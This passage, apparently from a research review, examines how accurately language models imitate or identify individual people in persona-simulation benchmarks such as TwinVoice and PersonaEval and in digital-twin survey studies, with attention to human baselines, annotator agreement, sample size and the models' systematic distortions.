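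People don't always write typical replies. One user in TwinVoice strings together exclamations such as "Wow wow wow". Suppose she sees a film poster on a bad day and writes "Looks fine", while one of the distractors is a stranger's excited reply. All three annotators could reasonably choose the stranger's reply and be wrong. Thirty annotators would probably make the same choice.

The vote therefore estimates which of the four replies looks most typical of the target person to outsiders. It corrects for one annotator's slip, such as overlooking a catchphrase, but not for misreadings that most annotators share.

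This means the majority vote isn't an upper limit on performance. A friend who knew about the bad day could do better, and so could a model that used a pattern in the history that strangers tend to miss. The vote also doesn't measure how consistent the target person is, which would require asking her to reply to the same post again. She might write "Looks fine" both times, even if readers find that reply untypical of her.

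Du and colleagues started with 8,045 microblog samples, removed unsuitable ones, and ranked the rest by how much better the real reply matched the user than the closest distractor did. They used this ranking to choose the final 2,000. This method favours replies that are typical of the people who wrote them, so a vote for the most typical reply would probably be right less often on an unfiltered set.

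### GPT-5 shares the annotators' errors

The same calculation applies to GPT-5. Its kappa with the annotators was 0.634, which corresponds to about 73% raw agreement. GPT-5 was right on 60% of items, so if its errors were unrelated to the annotators' errors, it would have agreed with a typical annotator on only 43% of items.

GPT-5 and an annotator can both be right on at most 60% of items. The rest of their agreement, about 13% of items or more, must come from choosing the same wrong reply. That is at least six items out of 50, so a typical annotator made at least three in ten of GPT-5's 20 errors. If their errors were independent, the share would be closer to one in ten.

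GPT-5 thus resembled another annotator more than it resembled the target person. Like the annotators, it may have looked for the typical reply. Its agreement with them is part of the evidence that models are already close to people, but weaker evidence that GPT-5 can stand in for the target person, because two readers can reach similar scores by choosing the same distractors.

### Accuracy and agreement

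In TwinVoice, the target person wrote one of the four replies, so the right answer is a fact that doesn't depend on votes. This is an advantage over many other datasets, in which the official answer is itself a pooled human judgment, so "accuracy" means agreement with an earlier panel.

One GLUE task is to judge whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. The crowdworkers' vote matched the official label on 80.4% of items, while the model BERT matched it on 89.3%. Even when all five workers agreed, they matched the label only 89.4% of the time. Nangia and Bowman struggled to work out the rule behind the labels, whereas BERT had learned from 364,000 labelled examples. BERT may have been better than the crowdworkers at recognising duplicates, or only better at reproducing the labellers' habits.

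In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) distinguish a labeller's agreement with human labels from its *oracle accuracy*, which is how often its labels match the truth. They ask what agreement can reveal about oracle accuracy when nobody knows the truth. One of their theorems shows that a model's oracle accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with human labels if, when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one.

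The theorem follows from comparing a model's agreement with a human to its accuracy. The model agrees with the human when both are right or both make the same error. It is accurate when both are right or only the model is. Cases where both are right count toward both measures, so agreement can exceed accuracy only if shared errors outnumber the human errors that the model avoids.

Xu and colleagues tested the condition by asking people and models to find the most common colour or shape in pictures of coloured shapes, and it held. In the shape task, when the human label was wrong, the weaker of two models was right 58% of the time and the stronger one 90%.

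On TwinVoice the condition fails. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on about 73% of items but was right on only 60%, so it repeated a typical annotator's error more often than it found a reply the annotator had missed. A researcher who relied on the theorem without knowing the real replies would have concluded that GPT-5 was right at least 73% of the time. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting some true labels to check the condition. Errors in judging a stranger's personality may be more alike than errors in counting shapes, because people may all rely on the same misleading clue.

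When the majority label is treated as the correct answer, a low score can also reflect disagreement among the annotators who chose it. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, note that if 60% of experts choose the majority label for an item, another expert of the same kind will match it about 60% of the time. They tested this on chest X-rays labelled by five radiologists. Three other radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time when the five were nearly or fully unanimous, and 63% of the time when the five split three to two.

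Disputed items can also hide a model's weakness. One task, spotting medical devices in the X-rays, was scored with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. The radiologists scored 0.98 where the labels were nearly or fully unanimous, more than 0.22 above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On items that split three to two, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models scored slightly higher. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement.

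That would be useful for TwinVoice too, but for a different reason. The real reply is known, so items on which the annotators split can still show who identifies it more accurately. Items on which all the annotators chose the same wrong reply would be especially interesting, because they would show whether a model also chooses that reply or detects something that people overlook.

### One reader or a panel

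GPT-5 trailed the average annotator by four points and their majority vote by six. The four-point gap compares the model with individual annotators. The six-point gap also reflects the benefit of pooling several people's answers, since the model's answers were not pooled.

Pooling labels can help models about as much as it helps people. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a passage was about gun control. The three of them and 13 language models each labelled 100 texts per study. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

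The study first compared individual models with individual humans, then replaced one side with its majority vote. Using the majority vote of the three humans raised alpha by 0.08 on average, and using that of the models raised it by 0.07. Both humans and models evidently had individual quirks that a vote could remove.

The models and the human annotators had trouble with the same texts. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, a model matched one human on about 89% of texts when the other two humans agreed, but on 66% when those two disagreed. These tasks had two possible labels, so guessing would match about half the time. Nakamura and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous texts and unclear instructions. Rewriting the instructions for one study raised human agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64.

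None of this shows that pooling improved accuracy, because the tasks had no independently correct answers. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a majority can overrule a minority reading that is just as defensible. In TwinVoice, the outvoted annotator is sometimes even the one who identified the real reply.

A fair comparison would therefore set one model against one annotator, or a pool of models against a pool of annotators. Forming a pool of models is difficult. Du and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where repeated runs give nearly the same answer, and repeated runs barely helped on PersonaEval. So the pool would need different models, which are rarely equally good.

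The three best models on the full social set were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5-Chat and DeepSeek-V3. Even if their errors were independent, a majority vote with random tie-breaking would be right about 55% of the time, hardly better than Claude Sonnet 4's 54% alone. If the models share errors, as GPT-5 and the annotators do, the vote could easily do worse than the best single model.

The choice of baseline also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model could replace an assistant who answers messages in someone else's name should compare it with one reader rather than a panel of three, because one person would do that job. Someone who wants to know how much a person's old posts reveal should use the best result available from a person, a panel or a model. A majority vote is useful for this second purpose only as a minimum estimate of how much the posts reveal.

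### Does agreement cap a model's accuracy?

Many researchers have treated agreement between annotators as the upper limit on a model's accuracy. This seems reasonable because if people agree on the right answer only 77% of the time, it is hard to see how a machine could be right more often.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017) looked for the origin of the claim that agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on machine performance, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*. They quote six papers that state it, some by prominent researchers, but none of the six cites a source. A professional literature search service found no source either, but it did find six papers that reported 20 systems scoring higher than the agreement between annotators. One of these systems detected deception in data from real trials, a task on which people agreed little and did only slightly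 better than chance.

People kept making the claim, and Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) answered it with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. In the simplest one, each item is a single number, and two annotators label it 0 or 1. The higher the number, the more likely each annotator is to choose 1, but chance strongly affects their choices. Each annotator labels half of the 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learns from the combined labels. Both annotators and the model then label the same 100 new items.

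The model was trained on noisy labels, yet it agreed with each annotator more than the two annotators agreed with each other. Over 100 repetitions, kappa averaged about 0.35 between the model and an annotator, and 0.16 between the annotators.

A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, for the same reason that it can exceed a person's retest accuracy. Comparing two annotators involves noise from both, while comparing an annotator with a consistent model involves noise only from the annotator. This noise still limits how well any model can match the annotators, but that limit is higher than their agreement with each other.

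Agreement does help predict how well a model will do. Models tended to score higher when annotators agreed more, both in the simulations and in the published systems Boguslav and Cohen examined. Noisy labels are harder to learn from and harder to match, which may be why the idea that agreement caps a model's score seems natural.

When the correct answer is a matter of fact, as in TwinVoice, there is even less reason to treat annotator agreement as a cap on a model's accuracy. If three annotators all chose the same distractor on every item, they would agree 100% of the time and never be right. TwinVoice's annotators agree on 77% of items, and a model could be right more often than that if it found the real reply on items they got wrong. Du and colleagues treat human accuracy as a reference point instead of a strict upper bound.

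The simulations don't show that a model will beat human agreement in practice. In a second set, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators different thresholds for choosing 1, made them more consistent, and gave them a second piece of information that the model didn't have. The model still did better under many conditions, but it did worse when the missing information mattered enough. In persona simulation, the missing information may or may not matter that much. Annotators draw on a lifetime of dealing with people when they read a stranger's posts, and a model may lack some of what they use.

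## Whether the measured gap between models and annotators is reliable

Human readers scored higher than models in both TwinVoice and PersonaEval. In TwinVoice, the annotators' majority vote scored 66% and GPT-5 scored 60%, a six-point gap that could easily be luck on 50 items. The 22-point gap in PersonaEval is too large to be luck, but its size is hard to interpret because the volunteers answered a special selection of items.

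### Three items out of 50

GPT-5 got 30 of the 50 TwinVoice items right, and the human majority vote got 33. Both scores would probably have been different with another 50 posts. A 95% confidence interval reflects this variation. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives an interval of 46% to 72% for GPT-5 and 52% to 78% for the vote.

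Overlapping intervals don't prove that two scores are really the same, especially when both sides answered the same items. Items that both got right or both got wrong can't separate them, so the comparison depends on the items that only one of them got right. In this table the totals are real, and the four inner numbers are one invented pattern that fits them:

| | Vote right | Vote wrong | Total |
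|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 right | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| GPT-5 wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 |

GPT-5 and the majority vote score differently on 13 items, with the vote ahead on eight and GPT-5 ahead on five. Thirteen coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 58% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from an eight-point lead for GPT-5 to a 20-point lead for the vote.

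The majority vote's three-item lead over GPT-5 isn't convincing, however their errors overlap. Even if GPT-5 missed three items that the vote got right, and the vote missed none that GPT-5 got right, a split that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time, as often as three coin tosses all come out the same. To meet the usual 5% standard, the split would have to be at least six to zero.

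The annotators are a small sample too. TwinVoice had three, and three other people might have scored differently on the same posts. PersonaEval gives some idea of how much scores vary between people, because its 20 volunteers all answered the same items and scored between 82% and 98%. Three of those volunteers picked at random would usually have averaged within about four points of the whole group's average, and the gap between GPT-5 and the average TwinVoice annotator is also four points.

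### How many items would be enough

Suppose the true accuracies are 60% and 66%. A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If the model and the annotators answer separate sets of items, each set needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.66 \times 0.34)}{0.06^2} \approx 1{,}000$$

items. The 1.96 comes from the 95% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If both sides answer the same items, the number is roughly

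$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{0.06^2}$$

where *d* is the share of items that only one side gets right. GPT-5 and a typical annotator chose different replies on about 27% of items, judging by the kappa that Du and colleagues report. If the same holds for GPT-5 and the vote, *d* is at most 0.27, because some of their different choices may both be wrong. A *d* of 0.27 requires about 600 items, and a *d* of 0.15 about 330.

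Using the same replies for models and annotators helps because some replies are easy to recognise and others nearly impossible. An easy reply then helps both sides equally, whereas with separate sets one side may happen to get more of the easy ones, and it takes a large sample to even this out.

With 50 shared items and a *d* of 0.27, a real six-point gap had about a one in eight chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level. Detecting a three-point gap with the same probability would take four times as many items, so the gap gets harder to detect as models catch up with annotators.

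Only the human data are scarce. All seven models answered the full 2,000 social items, and Claude Sonnet 4's seven-point lead over GPT-5-Chat on them is far too large to be due to chance. TwinVoice ranks some models reliably against each other, but it provides much weaker evidence of where people belong in the ranking.

### An easy sample from a filtered pool

GPT-5-Chat scored 46.9% on all 2,000 social items, 13 points less than the 60% reported for the model on the 50 items in the human study. If those 50 were a random sample of the 2,000, it would get 30 or more right only about 4% of the time. The sample therefore looks easier than the full set, although the difference could be due to chance. Du and colleagues call the sample stratified, and if they took equal numbers from several categories, it may contain a larger share of easy items than the full set. They also call the model GPT-5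 in one place and GPT-5-Chat in another, so the two scores may come from different versions.

GPT-5 and the annotators saw the same posts, so the easy sample doesn't make the comparison between them unfair. But the vote's 66% can't be compared with other TwinVoice scores. Averages such as Claude Sonnet 4's 76.2% also include easier settings, and its 53.9% on the social items comes from the full set, which is harder than the sample. If the vote also lost 13 points on the full set, it would score about 53%, roughly the same as Claude. Nobody knows whether it would, because people and models may find different posts hard.

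The 2,000 items aren't a random sample of posts either, because Du and colleagues' filter favoured replies typical of the people who wrote them. This probably raises the scores of both models and people.

Consistent writers appear to be easier to imitate. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. The consistency of a reviewer's own texts was the most reliable predictor of a successful imitation, even though Gupta and Ishihara had already chosen reviewers who wrote consistently.

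The filter's effect on the gap is harder to predict. It removes many replies that are out of character but make sense in the situation, such as a curt answer to a rude post. If people are better than models at noticing such replies, the filter would hide some of the human advantage. If these replies mislead people more than models, the filter would make people look better than they are.

The choice of items can strongly affect a score. If the real reply in all 2,000 items resembles the record more than any distractor does, a program that picks the most similar option, using the same similarity measure as the filter, would score 100%. That score would not be evidence that the program understood anyone.

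### Choosing items that models get wrong

PersonaEval's item selection puts the models at a disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues discarded the items that were easy for Qwen-max, about 81,400 out of 110,000. Qwen-max had named the right speaker on all of those, and it scored 36.1% on the remaining 28,565.

With the discarded items put back, its accuracy would be about 83%:

$$\frac{81{,}400 + 0.361 \times 28{,}565}{110{,}000} \approx 0.83$$

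This assumes that the 110,000 items no longer included the very short replies, which Zhou and colleagues removed separately. If those replies were still in the pool, the figure would be lower. Either way, the published scores measure performance on difficult dialogue, not the share of ordinary conversations in which a model can tell who is speaking.

Zhou and colleagues filtered for hard cases and accept that this may cause bias. They say the resulting set is most reliably hard for Qwen models and models of similar ability, and they advise anyone who wants a more general benchmark to filter with several different models. Filtering with several models would still lower model scores, because models share many of their errors.

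The 50 items in the human study passed a second filter, which kept only confident errors by DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues defend this choice as conservative, and it does answer the concern that the volunteers got easier items than the models did. The human average of 90.8% on these items is also fairly precise. Based on the spread among the 20 volunteers, the 95% confidence interval for the average among similar people is about 89% to 92.5%.

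But the defence doesn't establish how large the gap is. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on the 50 items because Zhou and colleagues chose only items it had answered wrongly, so a 91-point gap between it and the volunteers would be meaningless. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.8% comes from the whole benchmark, and its score on the 50 items could be much lower.

Items that are hard for a model aren't necessarily hard for people. A model is often confidently wrong when it gives a misleading clue more weight than the correct one, as Claude did with "Mr. Weasley". When a passage contains no useful clue, a well-calibrated model spreads its probability over the candidates, so the item would not appear among the confident errors. People would do badly on such items too.

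The human score on a random sample could therefore be lower than 90.8%. Zhou and colleagues expect it to be higher, partly because they checked many items by hand and found them easy for people. They could test this by giving volunteers a random sample.

### The same faults in other benchmarks

Small or special samples were a problem for human baselines long before persona simulation. By 2023, the best systems had beaten the human scores on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reported that on almost every task, the human scores came from only part of the test set, while systems were scored on all of it. People had answered 300 of 1,400 items on one task and about 3% of the test set on another.

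Testing people on a random part of a test set makes the human score less precise but doesn't bias it. Other differences in how human scores were obtained are more likely to cause bias. Most tasks used a majority vote, while one averaged individual scores. For six tasks, the researchers admitted only crowdworkers who had scored at or above the median in training. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay contributed to some of the low human scores. They also found wrong and ambiguous answers in the test data. A system can learn from training examples to reproduce the quirks behind such answers, while a person who reasons correctly is marked wrong.

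The problem extends beyond SuperGLUE. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines with a checklist covering their design, execution and reporting. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for a different field, lists some of what readers need to know about human participants: how many there were, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Under the standard, researchers should also give a reason if the human score is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's score. In the main text of the TwinVoice paper, Du and colleagues give the number of annotators and call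 them experts but don't say in what. Their introduction compares GPT-5 only with the majority vote, not with the average annotator.

Missing details about a human baseline matter because the conditions they describe can change whether models or people score higher. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 101 benchmarks that ask questions about images. Only 49 reported a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't say how many people took part. One report gave a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues note that these gaps in documentation don't show that the original studies were careless.

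A further test used 960 questions from ten benchmarks to measure how much viewing conditions affect human accuracy. People who saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question were right 66.9% of the time. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81% of the time. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of the 20 models, 13 scored higher than the people who saw the image briefly, but only six scored higher than the people who had unlimited time. Those six included GPT-6-Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both released in 2026.

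Time and effort also matter when annotators read a stranger's posts, although that task has no exact equivalent of an 80-millisecond glimpse. A TwinVoice social item includes 15 earlier exchanges on average, in a prompt of about 1,400 tokens. An annotator on the fortieth item may skim the history and miss a catchphrase, while a model processes the whole prompt every time. The volunteers in PersonaEval had no time limit and could use translation tools, which may explain a little of their higher score.

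### When people write the replies

Wellyanto and colleagues had people write replies as the target person, which TwinVoice and PersonaEval did not. Ten groups of three friends played a game in which they took turns as interrogator, target and impersonator. Each chat lasted up to ten minutes, and each round had a $10 prize. The group discussed a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator couldn't just ask about a birthday present.

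In the machine version, Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated one of the paper's authors using a personality test, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages from his conversations. His friends acted as interrogators and didn't know that a machine was taking part.

| Imitator | Other player in the chat | Interrogator chose the imitator | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
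| Friend | The real target | 13 of 30 rounds | 27% to 61% |
| Machine | The real target | 7 of 20 rounds | 18% to 57% |
| Machine | A friend, also imitating the target | 7 of 10 rounds | 40% to 89% |

A perfect imitation would win about half its rounds against the real target. Friends won 43%, so people who know each other are either quite good at imitating each other or hard to tell apart in a ten-minute chat. The model won 35%, eight points less than friends, but it did better than friends when the two competed directly. Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that none of these three results is distinguishable from chance.

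The comparison has other weaknesses. The human rounds had 30 different targets, while the machine rounds had only one. The target in the machine rounds also had to keep up two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself. The imitators had different information, since the machine could search ten years of messages while the friends relied on having known him for years. Gemini 1.5 Pro is also far behind the models of late 2026.

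Other studies of human imitators concern literary style. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes a 2009 experiment in which lay people read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and then described their own day in his style. Two author-identification programs attributed the results to McCarthy half the time, though a later replication suggests that this was somewhat exaggerated. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), trained writers and AI both imitated published authors. Readers preferred the AI's imitations overall, but in one imitation of Junot Díaz all three expert readers found the human version closer in style. Someone who can learn McCarthy's sparse sentences from a few pages may still be unable to predict what a particular stranger would write to a friend.

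Recent work on ordinary writers has used newer models but a different human standard. Gupta and Ishihara tested models available in January 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and counted an imitation as successful if it was as close to the reviewer's real text as two texts by one author typically are to each other. Most of the models struggled to meet this standard. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied phrases and sentences from the sample far more than human authors reuse their own. Because the standard is based on the target person's own consistency, a human imitator might also have failed to meet it.

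The choice of judges also affects the result. In *Individual Turing Test*, five strangers chose some simulated replies at least as often as the target person's real ones, while seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Both groups were very small.

### Designing an adequate comparison

Researchers could settle the multiple-choice question with a manageable study. They would draw at least 600 items at random from the original posts, before any filter for typical replies and without using a model's errors to choose them. Current models and human annotators would then answer the same items with the same history, options and instructions. The researchers could still report results for easy and hard items separately.

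If 30 annotators answered 60 items each, every item would have three human answers. At three minutes an item, this would take 90 hours of paid work. The 95% interval for the difference between a model and a human reader would extend about four points or less either way. That is narrow enough to confirm a six-point gap in most cases, and a result near zero would rule out a large gap. The calculation should treat both the posts and the annotators as samples, because the aim is to learn about other posts and people.

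The researchers should also decide which human score to use before they collect answers. For a single model, that should be the average annotator's score. Publishing the answers to every item would let others compare newer models with the same people without paying for the human study again.

In a study of written replies, strangers and models should imitate the target person from the same record. Friends of that person could form a separate group, since they know things that aren't in the record. Acquaintances would then see the real reply beside an imitation and try to pick the real one, without knowing who or what wrote the imitation. The study would need many target people, because one person may be unusually easy or hard to copy.

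This would take more judgments than the multiple-choice study. If human imitators really pass 43% of the time and a model 35%, confirming the difference with 80% power would take about 580 independent judgments of the humans and another 580 of the model. If each judgment required a ten-minute chat, that would be almost 200 hours of conversation. Single replies are a weaker test of an imitation, but an acquaintance could judge dozens of them in an hour.

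## Why models miss what is particular to a person

Even a large, careful comparison with human readers would show how far a model falls short, but not why. The reason affects how a developer can improve a digital twin. The developer has to ask the person more questions if the record lacks the necessary information, but more questions may not help if the model doesn't use information that is already there.

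Researchers have two other explanations. A model may default to what is typical of people in general, or of people with the same age, sex and politics. The training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant may also make it worse at imitating people who are very unlike an assistant. All four explanations could be true together, and the largest study of digital twins contains some evidence for each.

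### Nineteen new studies of the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, went back to the Twin-2K-500 panel, whose members had already answered more than 500 questions. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods, misinformation and hiring by algorithm. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance. An outcome was a single measure, such as how willing someone was to share a certain article. (Ahn and colleagues later reanalysed these data as the Megastudy.)

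Peng and colleagues made each twin by pasting the person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, into a prompt for GPT-4.1. The twin then answered the same new questions as the person. For comparison, they ran the model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and with an "empty persona" that contained no information about anyone.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
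|---|---|---|
| Full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's on the response scale, as in the original Twin-2K-500 study. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins who gave higher answers, averaged over all outcomes. The correlation is above zero for the empty persona because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the model reacted to the wording.

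By the first measure, the full record of hundreds of answers about a person did better than the demographic facts by only 0.002, a difference that could easily be chance. By the second measure, the record helped, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

Correlation and accuracy can give different results because twins can rank people correctly but get their scores wrong. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins with only demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins with full records might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, but only the second pair puts the people in the right order. On the real question about lack of control, the full record similarly raised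 the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Changing the set-up made little difference. The best version, GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, reached a correlation of 0.232. A summary about a tenth as long as the full record did roughly as well, so either the omitted detail was redundant or the model made little use of it.

Correlations were higher for cognitive questions, personality and attitudes to technology, and lower for questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. They were also lower for politics, which is surprising because political views were among the things models predicted best in the other datasets Ahn and colleagues examined. Perhaps a person's party predicts their answers to familiar policy questions better than their responses to new political scenarios.

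### The five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors and described five distortions. They hadn't predicted these in advance, so this part of the study is exploratory.

*Insufficient individuation* means the twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the empty persona's (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real person's (0.252 away).

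*Stereotyping* means relying too much on demographic facts. The twins' answers were even closer to those of twins given only demographics, at a distance of 0.132. The study has since been published in *Science Advances*. The publisher's release, in Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors' of the people*, describes stereotyping as answering like an average woman instead of a particular woman.

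*Representation bias* means that twins are more accurate for some people than for others. The twins were more accurate for participants with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

*Ideological bias* was a consistent lean in the views the twins expressed. Their answers showed more trust in other people than the participants' answers did, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm. The twins also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive and rated creative ideas lower when the ideas were attributed to a human.

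*Hyper-rationality* means that the twins showed more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they imitated. They also did not show the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior third product makes a similar but better one more popular. People tend to keep an option that is already selected, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous published scenario but not in a new one. The model had probably learned how people respond to the famous scenario from descriptions in its training data.

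### When the record doesn't contain the answer

A survey about personality and money may not reveal whether someone would share a particular article. In that case, even a clever reader could not predict the answer well from it.

Researchers can estimate what a record reveals without using a language model. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analyzed ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They used regression to separate the variation in ratings explained by facts about the raters, mostly demographic ones, from the variation explained by the texts. The facts about the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, and less than 10% in nine of the ten datasets. For the 2012 American presidential election, facts about voters, including their attitudes, explained 72% of the variation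 in how they voted.

They then gave language models the same kind of facts and asked for answers to election survey questions. One of the best models captured about 81% of the variation that a regression could explain. Where the regression explained less than a tenth of the variation, the models captured almost nothing. The regression result doesn't depend on the models, which are long obsolete. If age, gender and education barely affect how rude an email seems to someone, a newer model can't infer that person's rating from those facts either.

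This explains the poor results of demographic personas better than those of twins with long records. For the longer records, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a statistical method that combines many small decision trees, on each of the 106 outcomes with more than 650 participants. It was trained on some participants' records and answers, then used to predict the answers of others. Even with 650 people in the training data, the correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. The regression that Ahn and colleagues ran on the same studies explained 9% of the deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.30.

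Two methods reached the same modest figure, which suggests that the records don't reveal very much, though a better method or more participants might find more. A statistical method can only set a lower bound on the information in a record. With hundreds of answers per person and 650 people to learn from, it will miss many combinations of answers that matter.

The interviews that Park and colleagues conducted offer more direct evidence of missing information. Claude Opus 5.5 did about equally well when given either a person's interview or their other survey answers, and better when given both, so each source must have contained useful information that the other lacked.

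### When the model doesn't use what it has

The XGBoost comparison also supports the opposite explanation, that the records contained information GPT-4.1 didn't use. The twins' correlation matched XGBoost's when XGBoost was trained on about 180 participants. When it was trained on 650, XGBoost did better than the twins from the same records.

However, XGBoost, like Ahn and colleagues' regression, had the advantage of training on other people's answers to the same question. GPT-4.1 may have been given the relevant part of the record without anything to indicate that it was relevant.

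The twins were only as accurate as XGBoost trained on about 75 people, probably because a model also has to guess how people use the scale. XGBoost can learn from 75 real answers whether most people choose 2 or 6, but that may not be clear even from a perfect reading of one person's record.

A model may also give each fact about a person too little weight when it is given many facts. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single statement about a person, such as one about their tolerance for risk, changed a model's choice between two answers. When they put the same statement into a long personal profile, only 2 to 10% of the effect remained in base models, which have not been trained as assistants.

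The effect is measured in log odds. Suppose a statement on its own moves the probability of an answer from 50% to 80%, which raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1. If a tenth of the effect remains, the odds rise only to about 1.15:1 and the probability to 53%.

A smaller effect may be right, so it doesn't show that the model ignored the statement. If the profile already describes someone who skydives and trades options, learning that she likes risk adds little. The profiles were also synthetic, so no real person's answers could show how much weight the statement deserved. And the models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

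Comparing models with human readers is another test, because both work from the same text. In PersonaEval, people found clues to the speaker that models had missed, so part of the problem there is clearly that models don't use all the information they have. In TwinVoice, where memory recall was one of the models' weak capabilities, annotators did only slightly better than GPT-5. Either those microblog histories contained few other clues, or people and models overlooked the same ones.

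### Drifting towards an average or a stereotype

A reader who is unsure about a person will guess what most people would say, or what most people of that kind would say. The results of such guessing can look contradictory. Simulated people are often too similar to one another, and yet the differences between simulated groups are often too large. The variance of a set of answers shows how both can be true:

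$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between group averages} + \text{average variance within groups}$$

Suppose Democrats and Republicans, in equal numbers, rate a policy from 0 to 10. Real Democrats average 6 and real Republicans 4, with a standard deviation of 2.5 within each party. The variance is 1 between the parties and 6.25 within them, or 7.25 in total. Suppose also that simulated Democrats average 7 and simulated Republicans 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each party. The variance is then 4 between the parties and 0.25 within them, or 4.25 in total. The simulated public is less varied than the real one, although its parties are twice as far apart. Party accounts for 14% of the variance among the real people and 94% in the simulation.

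In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a test of whether surveys of digital twins could reproduce high-quality polls. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins both exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

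Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes the polling company's first test, in which simulated respondents came within four percentage points of the real figures for the whole population on common political questions. Within subgroups, the error averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Part of the error in the smallest groups may come from the human data, since a poll of 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 points.

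Still, some of what looks like averaging is good prediction from little information. If a record allows predictions that correlate with people's answers at 0.29, the predictions with the smallest squared error vary only 29% as much as the real answers. An ideal predictor would therefore fail the test for insufficient individuation. By Ahn and colleagues' measure, GPT-4.1's twins varied 63% as much as people in these studies, which is too little for a realistic sample but more than the information they had about individuals could justify.

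An ideal predictor could also fail the stereotyping test. Suppose that predictions can correlate with people's real answers at most 0.2 when based on demographics alone, and at most 0.29 when based on the full record. The best prediction from the full record would then typically be 0.96 standard deviations from the person's real answer, but only 0.21 from the best prediction based on demographics. This predictor would count as stereotyping by Peng and colleagues' standard, even though it made the best possible use of the record.

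Exaggerated group differences are much better evidence. An ideal predictor given only demographic facts would still get each group's average answer right, so a model that puts Democrats and Republicans twice as far apart as they are is wrong about the groups. Chen and colleagues found the same error with demographic profiles, and the Pew results suggest that it persists in digital twins.

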